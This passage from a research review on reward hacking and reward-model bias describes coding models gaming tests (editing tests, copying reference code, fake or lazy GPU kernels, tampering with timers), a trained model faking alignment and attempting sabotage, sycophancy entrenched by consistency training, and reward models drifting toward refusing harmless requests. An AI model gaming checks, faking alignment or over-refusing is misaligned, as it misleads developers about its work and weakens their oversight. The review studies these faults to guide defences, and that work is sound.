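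That leaves 48.7% right answers. If Qwen had almost never abstained before, it had been getting about 67% right, so nearly half of its abstentions replaced right answers. Abstaining at random would have lost about 28 right answers per 100 questions instead of 19, so Qwen did somewhat better than chance. Whether the extra abstention is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong medical answer is than none. On open-ended questions, the same reward did not reduce wrong answers, because the starting model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

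Amatya and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they reproduced KnowRL, a method that gives a reward of 2 for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Every run that used the released learning rate or skipped the initial imitation stage ended in refusals. Another run avoided this, so the reward does not always lead to collapse.

They also show how declining questions can make a model look more accurate. After training with another method, FLAME, the model's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%. But the share of questions it declined also rose, from 81.2% to 85.1%, and its accuracy over all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

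Saying less did not always remove useful information. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that a yes-or-no reward based on retrieved evidence cut the number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost everything the model dropped was wrong or unsupported. On short questions, the model learned to abstain when uncertain and was as accurate as before on those it answered.

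Some newer methods adjust the reward for abstaining during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search for information, gives a larger reward for declining questions that the model seems unable to answer. It lowers this reward when the model declines too often across a batch and raises it when the model declines too rarely.

For long answers, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried two ways to stop a policy from avoiding errors by giving brief or uninformative replies. One compared the number of claims in the policy's answer with the number in the original model's. The other rewarded the policy when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, but this barely increased the number of claims. The researchers suspect the judge kept choosing the short answers because the original model's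 long ones contained so many errors.

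## Coding models: blocked test exploits and faults that remain in agent tasks

Developers often train coding models, like reasoning models, with automatic tests instead of a reward model. But a program can pass its tests without doing what it is supposed to do, and some developers who blocked one way of cheating soon found the model using another.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual way to build a training task from a real software project. Developers take a bug report, the version of the project from before the repair, and a set of tests that fail on that version and pass on the repaired one. The model edits the project without seeing the tests, and its reward depends on whether the edited version passes them. The tests cover only some of the program's behaviour, so passing them is a proxy for a correct repair. Known exploits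 include changing or deleting tests, writing code that handles only the tested inputs, ending the program early with a success signal, and searching the training environment for the original repair.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) estimates how many tasks are open to exploits, which it defines as edits that pass the tests but behave differently from the reference repair. Single-attempt attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. Wrong answers that pass are rarer on public leaderboards, where model reviewers found 12 in 1,344 checked results on DeepSWE and 4 in 142 on Terminal-Bench 2. These low rates do not rule out a problem during training, because an exploit that a model seldom uses at the start can become common if it earns a reward on tasks where legitimate attempts fail.

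### Training models to write fast GPU code

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, the type of chip that does most of the computing for AI. In kernel training, the model receives a working program written with PyTorch, a standard library, and must write kernels that produce the same output faster. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, scored each attempt like this:

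$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + \dfrac{\text{running time of the reference}}{\text{running time of the new program}} & \text{if the output is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A copy of the reference scores 1.3 because it is correct and exactly as fast, while an honest attempt with one bug scores zero. If every honest attempt in a GRPO batch fails, the copies are the only answers above average, and training makes copying more common. An early seven-billion-parameter model learned to copy the reference outright or keep it as a fallback behind a broken kernel.

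Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger starting model, partly to prevent copying. This model wrote kernels for the simplest steps and left the time-consuming ones, which were worth speeding up, to PyTorch. The researchers then tightened the checks, giving zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made functions. With 16 attempts per task, the finished model solved 82% of the test tasks correctly, compared with 56% for its starting model. But they report no exploit rates, and they changed the starting model between the two exploits, so their results cannot show that blocking copying caused the partial shortcut.

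When training the AutoTriton model, its developers gave zero reward to any answer without the marker that declares a kernel in the Triton language. A model can satisfy that rule by declaring a kernel and never using it. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the released AutoTriton on the first level of KernelBench, a standard set of kernel tasks, and found that about 10% of its answers were still exploits. There is no matching rate for a version trained without the rule, so it is unclear how many exploits the rule prevented.

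Liu and colleagues used a stricter check, which counted an answer as wrong if no Triton kernel ran. A wrong answer received a reward of 0, and a correct one received 1 plus its speed relative to the reference, up to a limit of 3. They also trained a model without the check, keeping the other settings the same. That model stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the model trained with the check kept producing more kernels at least as fast as the reference.

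But the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The model was writing a real kernel for a trivial step, such as a sum, and leaving the rest to PyTorch, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimisation. In one example, its kernel accounted for 0.014% of GPU running time.

The reward gives the model little reason to try for faster code. On a single attempt, a correct program that only matches the reference's speed earns 2, and one that is 20% faster earns 2.2. If the slower program always works, trying for the faster one raises the expected reward only when its chance of success is above 91%.

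To correct this, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. They also discarded training samples in which this share was below 30% and kept all those above 40%. The lazy kernel in the example would receive almost no extra reward, while one that covered 86% of the running time would receive 0.86. Together, the two changes raised the share of substantially faster kernels well above its earlier ceiling. The table shows results on KernelBench's second level, with exploits counted as wrong answers.

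| Model | At least as fast as the reference | At least 1.2 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 30.6% | 9.2% |
| Liu and colleagues' 8B model, before reward training | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| The same model, after reward training with all the fixes | 46.0% | 20.0% |

Real quality rose, although the last two rows reflect all the reward training, not only the fixes. Small gains also grew faster than large ones. Before reward training, 64% of the kernels that at least matched the reference's speed were 1.2 times as fast, but afterwards only 43% were. Some of the others may be legitimate kernels for programs with little room for improvement. Only 0.8% of the trained model's kernels and 3.6% of GPT-5's were 1.2 times as fast as a version of the reference that PyTorch's compiler had already optimised.

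Liu and colleagues don't report how often the unchecked model wrote lazy kernels, so the check may have exposed an existing habit rather than shifted the model from fake kernels to lazy ones. The same uncertainty applies to the refusals that Miao and colleagues saw after a length penalty. If lazy kernels did replace fake ones, the change was an improvement, because a lazy kernel at least belongs to a program that works as described.

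A model can turn to many other exploits. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, identified six kinds. In some, the custom kernel never ran, and in others it ran but did nothing useful, for instance by copying numbers unchanged or computing a result that the program ignored. An automatic check that the main program can reach the kernel catches kernels that are never called, but it misses useless ones that run. These would also pass the check in *Dr. Kernel*, which only requires that some kernel runs. Tehrani and colleagues therefore also had GPT-5 read the code, with a list of known exploits and a label for unfamiliar ones. The trained model's share of correct kernels rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the paper doesn't report how often the model tried each exploit before and after the checks were added.

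Other exploits interfere with the timing. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports an 18-fold speed-up that was entirely artificial because the model had distorted the measurement. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernel-writing agents, checks flagged 589 submissions as exploits, or 14.5% of the total. The most common kind, at 6.4% of all submissions, saved time by calculating less precisely than the task required. A further 3.3% tampered with the timing functions, 2.5% hid work from the timer and 1.6% replayed stored results. Banning one of these exploits would therefore leave several others available, but because these are benchmark submissions, they don't show how blocking one exploit in training affects the others.

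### Removing the leaked answers

For tasks based on software projects, developers can often remove the shortcut instead of penalising its use. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models found completed fixes in a project's version history and copied working code from leftover files. Its developers deleted this material, and they restored protected test files before scoring so that models could not improve their results by editing them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training that combines similar cleaning with a penalty. A judge model examines each submission that passes the tests, and those it classifies as exploits receive no reward.

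*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, suggests that watching a model in training is not enough to find the exploits in its training environments. After cleaning the environments, Xiaomi had a separate agent search them for remaining exploits, and it found many that the developers had not seen during training. Xiaomi closed these and repeated the search until the agent could find no more. This is a sensible way to deal with unlisted neighbouring exploits, because it looks for them before the policy has learned them. However, the search is limited by the agent's ability, and a more capable policy may later find exploits that the agent missed.

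None of the three gives exploit rates before and after the changes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) provides the best evidence on long series of patches, using simulated rule systems, including pharmaceutical patents and credit cards. Over 100 rounds of exploiting and patching, the models' best scores levelled off early, but the number of loopholes found kept growing. Many patches targeted the visible form of an exploit and left its mechanism intact, and later answers used the same mechanism in more compliant-looking language. AutoTriton's rule also had this weakness, because it required a kernel to appear in the code, while the reward for GPU time depended on how much of the work the kernel did.

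### Safety training that worked in chat but not in agent tasks

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also learn to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pre-trained model information about ways to exploit tests, either in additional training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's model training. The model learned to exploit the tasks, as the researchers had expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent, although none of the tasks called for this.

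The researchers next applied standard safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. The model then behaved well in chat tests but continued to misbehave in agent tasks, where it uses tools and acts over many steps. A developer who tested it only in chat would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues cite the result as an example of a fix that works on prompts like those used in training while the fault persists elsewhere.

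Persistence differs from relocation, in which suppressing a fault in one setting strengthens it in another. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of chat tests and 30% of agent tests, and safety training cuts the chat rate to 1%. If the agent rate stays at 30%, the training reduced the fault only in chat. If the agent rate rises to 45% while a control model without the safety training stays at 30%, the training made the fault worse in agent tasks. Chat tests alone cannot distinguish these cases, but the remedies differ. The first calls for broader training, whereas more of the same training could make the second worse. The persistence that MacDiarmid and colleagues describe is evidence that the training was too narrow, but does not by itself show that the fault moved.

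Three remedies worked. The first was to stop the model from exploiting the tasks, which removed the source of the wider misbehaviour. The second was to make the safety training more varied, which addresses the gap between chat and agent tasks. The third was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learned the exploits, but the wider misbehaviour no longer followed, so the spread depended partly on whether the training presented cheating as forbidden. A model trained with inoculation prompting can still cheat, so developers would still need sound tests to get good code from it.

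Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can also hide a fault instead of removing it.

### When consistency strengthens a fault

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to related prompts. It uses the model's own answers as targets, so it needs few or no human labels. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) presents it as a remedy for both faults. The model answers a plain question and is then trained to give the same answer when the user adds an opinion or wraps the question in text designed to defeat its safety rules. This works if the plain answer was good.

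Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested models for which that was often untrue. They took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights and trained copies to have one of four faults. They then applied seven consistency methods, in 602 runs, and measured each fault before and after. The last two columns of the table show the average change, in percentage points, for methods that match a model's internal activations and for those that match its written answers.

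| Fault trained into the model | Runs in which it became rarer, all methods | Matching activations | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the reward | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading cue | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Confirming a user's wrong answer | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The table shows that the same procedure can weaken an existing fault in one model and strengthen a different fault in another. Each model had been trained to have a single fault, and the researchers measured that fault. The models that became more sycophantic were not the ones that stopped exploiting rewards, so the table is not evidence that exploitation turned into sycophancy.

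Africa and Mani suggest that the results differed because sycophantic answers were more uniform than exploits. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, so training a model on its own answers reinforced that pattern, while exploits varied much more. The starting model also mattered, as sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in copies of the base Llama models but hardly changed in copies of the versions already trained to follow instructions. This may explain the better results in the 2025 paper, which used models whose plain answers were usually not sycophantic.

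Some models were trained on a single answer of their own to each prompt, without scoring or selection, as a control to help separate the effect of consistency from that of extra training. Their sycophancy fell by 0.7 points. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when models trained on the most confident of three answers, and by 7.8 when they trained on answers they had revised. Choosing answers with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, also reduced exploitation and increased sycophancy. The GRPO length experiment used the same reward model.

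One result concerns an off-target fault, compliance with harmful requests. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures how far a model helps with such requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. The direction is consistent, but the score started so close to zero that it could hardly have fallen. Further training of almost any kind might have weakened the models' refusals, and comparing harmful compliance with the single-answer control would show how much of the rise came from consistency. Lamparth and colleagues list this study among earlier cases of reward bias substitution that were not given that name. However, most of the methods had no separate reward model whose remaining biases the policy could exploit, so the mechanism behind the length experiment does not directly apply.

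*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that consistency training can reduce many faults, but that a poorly chosen method can entrench them. Matching written answers worked best for misbehaviour that runs through a whole response, and matching internal signals worked best when added text had triggered the fault. In Africa and Mani's exploratory runs with 70-billion-weight models, one per condition, consistency training eliminated broad misbehaviour but increased reward exploitation, the fault it had reduced most in smaller models. Results from a small model may therefore not hold for a large one.

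## How often fixes move the problem, and which fixes held

Nobody has measured how often suppressing one artifact strengthens another, and the published cases are not a fair sample. Researchers who propose fixes tend to publish the ones that work, while those who study side effects tend to publish cases where something went wrong. Companies probably try many more fixes than either group describes.

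Papers that report success also rarely include the measurements needed to count how often fixes move the problem. A paper about padding usually reports answer length and an overall quality score, and both can improve while the model becomes more flattering or more confident.

Even with complete data, the rate at which fixes move the problem would depend on how many features researchers checked. Suppose a fix changes only its target, and a researcher tests 20 other features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one feature will seem to have changed. Real changes would also be common, because two habits are seldom completely uncorrelated, so a penalty on one will usually shift the other a little. To measure a meaningful rate, developers would need to agree on which features to check and how large a change counts, and they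 have agreed on neither.

### A survey of 30 published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues come closest to counting how often fixes move the problem. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training, many of them about length bias, and sorted them by what happened to real quality after someone used the corrected reward to train a policy or select answers.

| Evidence about real quality | Works |
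|---|---|
| It fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| It rose, measured on the policy's own answers | 12 |
| No usable comparison | 13 |

None of the 30 reports enough about off-target features to rule out relocation.

The evidence for three of the five works in the top row comes from published results. Singhal and colleagues (2024) balanced their preference data so that length would no longer predict the preferred answer. In simulated comparisons with ordinary training, the resulting policy won 57% of the time on one dataset and 44% on another. When Bu and colleagues tried the same method, a GPT-4o judge preferred the resulting policy in 25% of comparisons and its rival in 45%. The policy's answers also shrank from 198 tokens before reward training to 125 after it, which suggests overcorrection. Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to DPO, and in one setting the win rate on summaries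 fell from about 56% to 45%. They reported that the drop was not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

The other two works had reported good results. Lamparth and colleagues found the losses when they re-tested the methods, one of which is the probe method from their own earlier paper.

The top row contains the five works, out of 30, in which quality fell in at least one setting. A method tested in many settings has more chances to be included, so five out of 30 is not a failure rate. The probe method, for example, is in that row although it improved results for four of five reward models. Nobody measured enough off-target features in these five cases to distinguish relocation from overcorrection, so the survey has no confirmed case of relocation among the 30 works.

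The lack of proof that any fix works does not show that most fail, either. The survey would have produced the same table even if the other 25 fixes had all worked perfectly, because their developers still would not have published the missing measurements. Before 2026, few people had a reason to collect the evidence that Lamparth and colleagues are asking for.

Some of the 12 favourable works have good evidence that answers improved. Shen and colleagues trained a small second model to absorb the preference for length, then compared the resulting policy with an ordinary one. Counting ties as half, people preferred the corrected policy 57% of the time, and two automatic judges preferred it about 60% of the time. Its answers were shorter in all six configurations. If the policy had shifted strongly towards a habit that people dislike, their choices would probably have shown it, although people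 often reward flattery and confidence.

ODIN, a 2024 method that gives a reward model separate outputs for length and quality, beat ordinary training at equal length in its developers' tests, but not in two other tests. Bu and colleagues found no advantage, with 28% wins and 31% losses. In the third test, ODIN's length-controlled win rate was 12%, compared with 19% for the policy trained the ordinary way. That run may have gone wrong, because the ODIN policy also scored below its own starting model.

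The works in the bottom row are missing different kinds of evidence. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted a sycophancy score from the reward and used best-of-N to select feedback on poems. With one reward model, selecting from more candidates made the feedback more sycophantic under the original reward and less sycophantic under the corrected one. But they did not measure the quality of the feedback. Other works in this row trained policies but had no comparison that isolates the effect of the fix.

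One of these works gives a hint that a fix moved the problem. The researchers reweighted preference pairs by their estimated effect on a reward-model benchmark, then retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on one easy set of safety questions fell by 44 points. They traced the fall to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Those pairs now counted for less, and the reward model had apparently started to favour refusing harmless requests. A policy trained with this reward model might have learned the same habit, but nobody trained one.

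### How common the conditions are

A fix can move the problem only if the reward has several flaws, and there is good evidence that reward models usually do. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, and all five had flaws involving length, hedging and agreement with users. Their scores also depended on an answer's position in a list of options. Moving the right answer from first place to last changed accuracy on school mathematics by between 4 and 37 percentage points, depending on the reward model. The scores also correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

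In an audit by Wang and colleagues, a leading reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate features that a stronger language model disliked. The audit used rewrites that kept each answer the same length, so a perfect correction for length would leave all ten flaws in place. It covered five invented prompt topics and used a language model as the judge, so the exact number matters less than the variety of flaws.

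These preferences can start with small imbalances in the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 preference pairs from the data behind several popular reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In a separate test with answers rewritten to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, the reward models tended to choose answers with the exaggerated feature (an average correlation of +0.36 between the feature's presence and their choices), while people slightly tended to choose answers without it (−0.12).

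The flaws must also be linked in a policy's answers. For example, replies that side with the user tend to be shorter, as noted earlier. Lamparth and colleagues also point to the experiment on training models to be warm, in which answers became more sycophantic and shrank from an average of 877 characters to 734. But researchers have measured few such links.

The common conditions therefore make relocation a reasonable thing to expect, without showing how often it happens or how much harm it does.

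### Training on counterfactual examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct all five biases they studied. To make new training pairs, they took existing preference pairs in which neither answer had the bias and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. For jargon, the rejected answer might now describe exercise as promoting "hemodynamic homeostasis". They then trained the reward model on 500 to 1,000 examples for each bias.

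To test the result, they made about 100 pairs of answers per feature that differed mainly in that feature, and had three people judge each pair. They then measured how often the reward model chose the biased answer and how often its choice disagreed with the human majority. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over four reward models.

| Feature | Choosing the biased answer | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
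|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The corrections for vagueness and jargon clearly worked. For the other three features, the intervals include zero, so the data do not show whether agreement with people improved or worsened. The intervals were calculated as if the results before and after training were separate samples, although both come from the same pairs of answers. A paired analysis might have given a clearer result.

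Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases in disagreement to overcorrection, which is plausible. Before the fix, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often. The new training pairs always taught them to reject these features, so the models moved away from human judgement. A developer could reasonably accept some disagreement about sycophancy, since it isn't clear that a reward model should match people's taste for flattery.

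They also corrected length, jargon and vagueness together, using 500 examples for each.

| Feature | Chose the biased answer, before | After the joint fix | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |

The reward models' preference for vague answers also fell, from about 61% to 38.5%. Their disagreement with people fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness. The joint fix therefore kept most of the benefit of the separate fixes, with fewer examples for each bias. This suggests that developers can correct several known flaws at once without one correction undoing another.

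For side effects, Bharadwaj and colleagues report only the score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. It hardly changed after the single fixes and fell by about 0.9% after the joint one. They had test pairs for all five features, so they could have checked how each fix affected the other four, but they report results only for the targeted features. That check would have been useful because the features overlap. Their example of a vague answer is a long series of headed points, so training against vagueness could also have changed the preference for lists.

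The results show that counterfactual examples can correct how a reward model scores fixed answers. Nobody trained a policy with these reward models, so the results don't show how a policy would respond to the corrected reward.

### Removing directions from a reward model

Fein and colleagues tested their corrections on selected answers as well as fixed ones. To remove a bias direction p, of length 1, from a reward model, they replace each internal activation h with

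$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

At α = 1, this removes the entire component along p. To correct several biases, they first make the directions perpendicular to each other, which avoids subtracting a shared component twice.

The method failed for sycophancy but worked well for hedging. Before the correction, the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model preferred a plain right answer to a hedged one 98% of the time on questions it could answer and 94% of the time on those it got wrong, averaged over four benchmarks. After the correction, the figures were 65% and 39%, so it tended to favour the hedged answer only on questions it got wrong. All five reward models changed in the same direction.

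The GRPO experiment used the same reward model. If the preference for confidence caused the overconfidence there, removing the hedging direction might also have prevented it, but the experiment did not include a run with that direction removed.

For length, Lamparth and colleagues compared the probe method with a length regression by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), similar to the one Shinoda and colleagues used. They had a small Llama model generate 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 mathematics problems, then selected the answer each reward model scored highest, with and without the corrections. In the table, a win rate above 50% means that the answers selected with the correction were better than those selected without it, after adjusting for length.

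| Reward model | Win rate, probe | Win rate, regression | Maths accuracy, uncorrected | Probe | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4% | 50.4% | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.8% | 51.2% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 51.7% | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.5% | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 46.2% | 48.7% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% |

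The probe improved chat answers for four of the five reward models, but three of those gains were under two points. It also raised average mathematics accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. That gain came entirely from DeBERTa, the oldest model and the one with the strongest bias towards long answers. The newer models had less bias to remove and benefited less.

With AllenAI's model, the probe reduced length bias as intended but made the chosen chat answers worse. The correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt moved from −0.061 to −0.011, where zero is ideal. The removed direction may have carried useful information, or the reward model's scores may have started to depend more on some other feature. Lamparth and colleagues cannot tell which, because they did not measure off-target features of the selected answers.

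The regression cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval prompts together. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

For example, suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to both the 100-word and 120-word answers to a simple question, and a score of 4 to both the 400-word and 420-word answers to a difficult one. Length makes no difference to the score within either question, but across all four answers the score rises by about 0.01 points per word. Subtracting 0.01 points per word leaves the shorter answer to each question with a score of 0 and the longer one with −0.2. The correction has removed the overall trend but created a preference for the shorter answer to each question.

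The comparison deserves some caution because three people, including both papers' lead authors, worked on both the probe method and the survey that found it superior. They published their code and reported their own method's failure with AllenAI's model. But they used the regression at its standard strength. Its developers had found that a stronger setting worked better on one benchmark, and had left the choice to users. The developers had also reported that the regression raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points when used in DPO training. Best-of-N with a small model is a different test from training, so both results may be right.

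Fein and colleagues checked for side effects by measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2. Removing several biases together lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, and no reward model lost more than two points. They did not study what happens when a policy trains on the corrected reward.

The change in the size of the rewards could affect training. In one Skywork model, the average gap between good and bad answers shrank from 20.2 points to 5.0 after the combined correction. A uniform reduction of that size would have the same effect on training as quadrupling β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A policy trained on such a reward might show fewer artifacts merely because it had changed less. A fair test would lower β to compensate.

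### Information-theoretic and causal methods

A regression or a single direction can miss a complicated bias. Suppose a reward model's score rises with length up to 200 words and then falls. The overall linear correlation could be zero even though length strongly affects the score. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, address this with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. Their method, DIR, trains a reward model to maximise

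$$I(\text{preference};\ \text{prompt, answers}) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\ b)$$

Here b is the unwanted feature, such as which of two answers is longer, and λ sets how strongly training discourages the reward model from using it. Neither term is practical to calculate exactly, so training replaces the first with the ordinary loss for predicting people's choices. For the second, a small extra network learns to predict b from the reward model's internal activations, while the reward model learns to make b as hard to predict as possible.

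Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, sycophancy and formatting. They report that it reduced these biases and improved the trained policies' scores on mathematics, knowledge and chat benchmarks. Lamparth and colleagues nevertheless put DIR among the 13 works without a usable comparison, because its results don't separate the effect of removing bias from general improvement at the tasks. They also found no measurements of off-target features in the trained policies.

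DIR can also overcorrect, since a large λ discards any information about quality that the feature carries. Someone must name b in advance, so the method does not protect against a habit that nobody has listed.

Several methods described as causal try to work without a complete list of artifacts. RRM (2025) adds training pairs that mix in answers to other prompts, so that features unrelated to the question stop predicting which answer wins. CROME (2026) has a language model list the qualities that should make an answer good, then creates examples that vary those qualities or hold them fixed. Kim and colleagues (2026) use counterfactual preference pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, but then also train a policy. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates from Lamparth and colleagues' summary.

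| Method | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model | Side effects measured in the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | 33.5% | 52.5% | Length, which fell |
| Kim and colleagues | 19.0% | 37.2% | Length, which fell |
| CROME | 52.4% | 59.9% | Length, which fell slightly, and refusals |

These are the largest gains among the contrary cases, and they come from trained policies. Each comes from a single family of policy models and has no error bars, so another training run might give a noticeably different figure. The length adjustment also does not correct for GPT-4's bias toward bold text, so the win rate could have risen if one of these fixes shifted a policy from padding to heavy formatting.

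Some fixes came with losses elsewhere. The accuracy of RRM's reward model on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, which its developers attribute to the subject matter rather than the method. One version of a causal reward model by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reduced the targeted bias after training, but another lowered accuracy at judging film reviews by up to 21 points. Some of the uncorrected models in that experiment scored below 50%, so the training may have failed for unrelated reasons.

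Flaws can remain even when a fix targets many at once. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of several reward models, so that a flaw in one would count for less. The selected answers improved, but they still showed habits that all the reward models favoured, such as writing longer summaries. PRISM (2025) targeted three shortcuts together and brought the reward model's reliance on each close to zero, but the paper did not check for others.

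CROME includes one of the few direct checks for a neighbouring habit. It compares how often answers selected by the corrected and uncorrected reward models refused harmless requests. Refusals were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common with the correction, at every number of candidates tested. That consistency is weaker evidence if the larger sets of candidates contained the smaller ones, and CROME gives no error bars. If the increase is real, it is small compared with the gain in win rate, and CROME would count as a successful fix that moved some of the problem.
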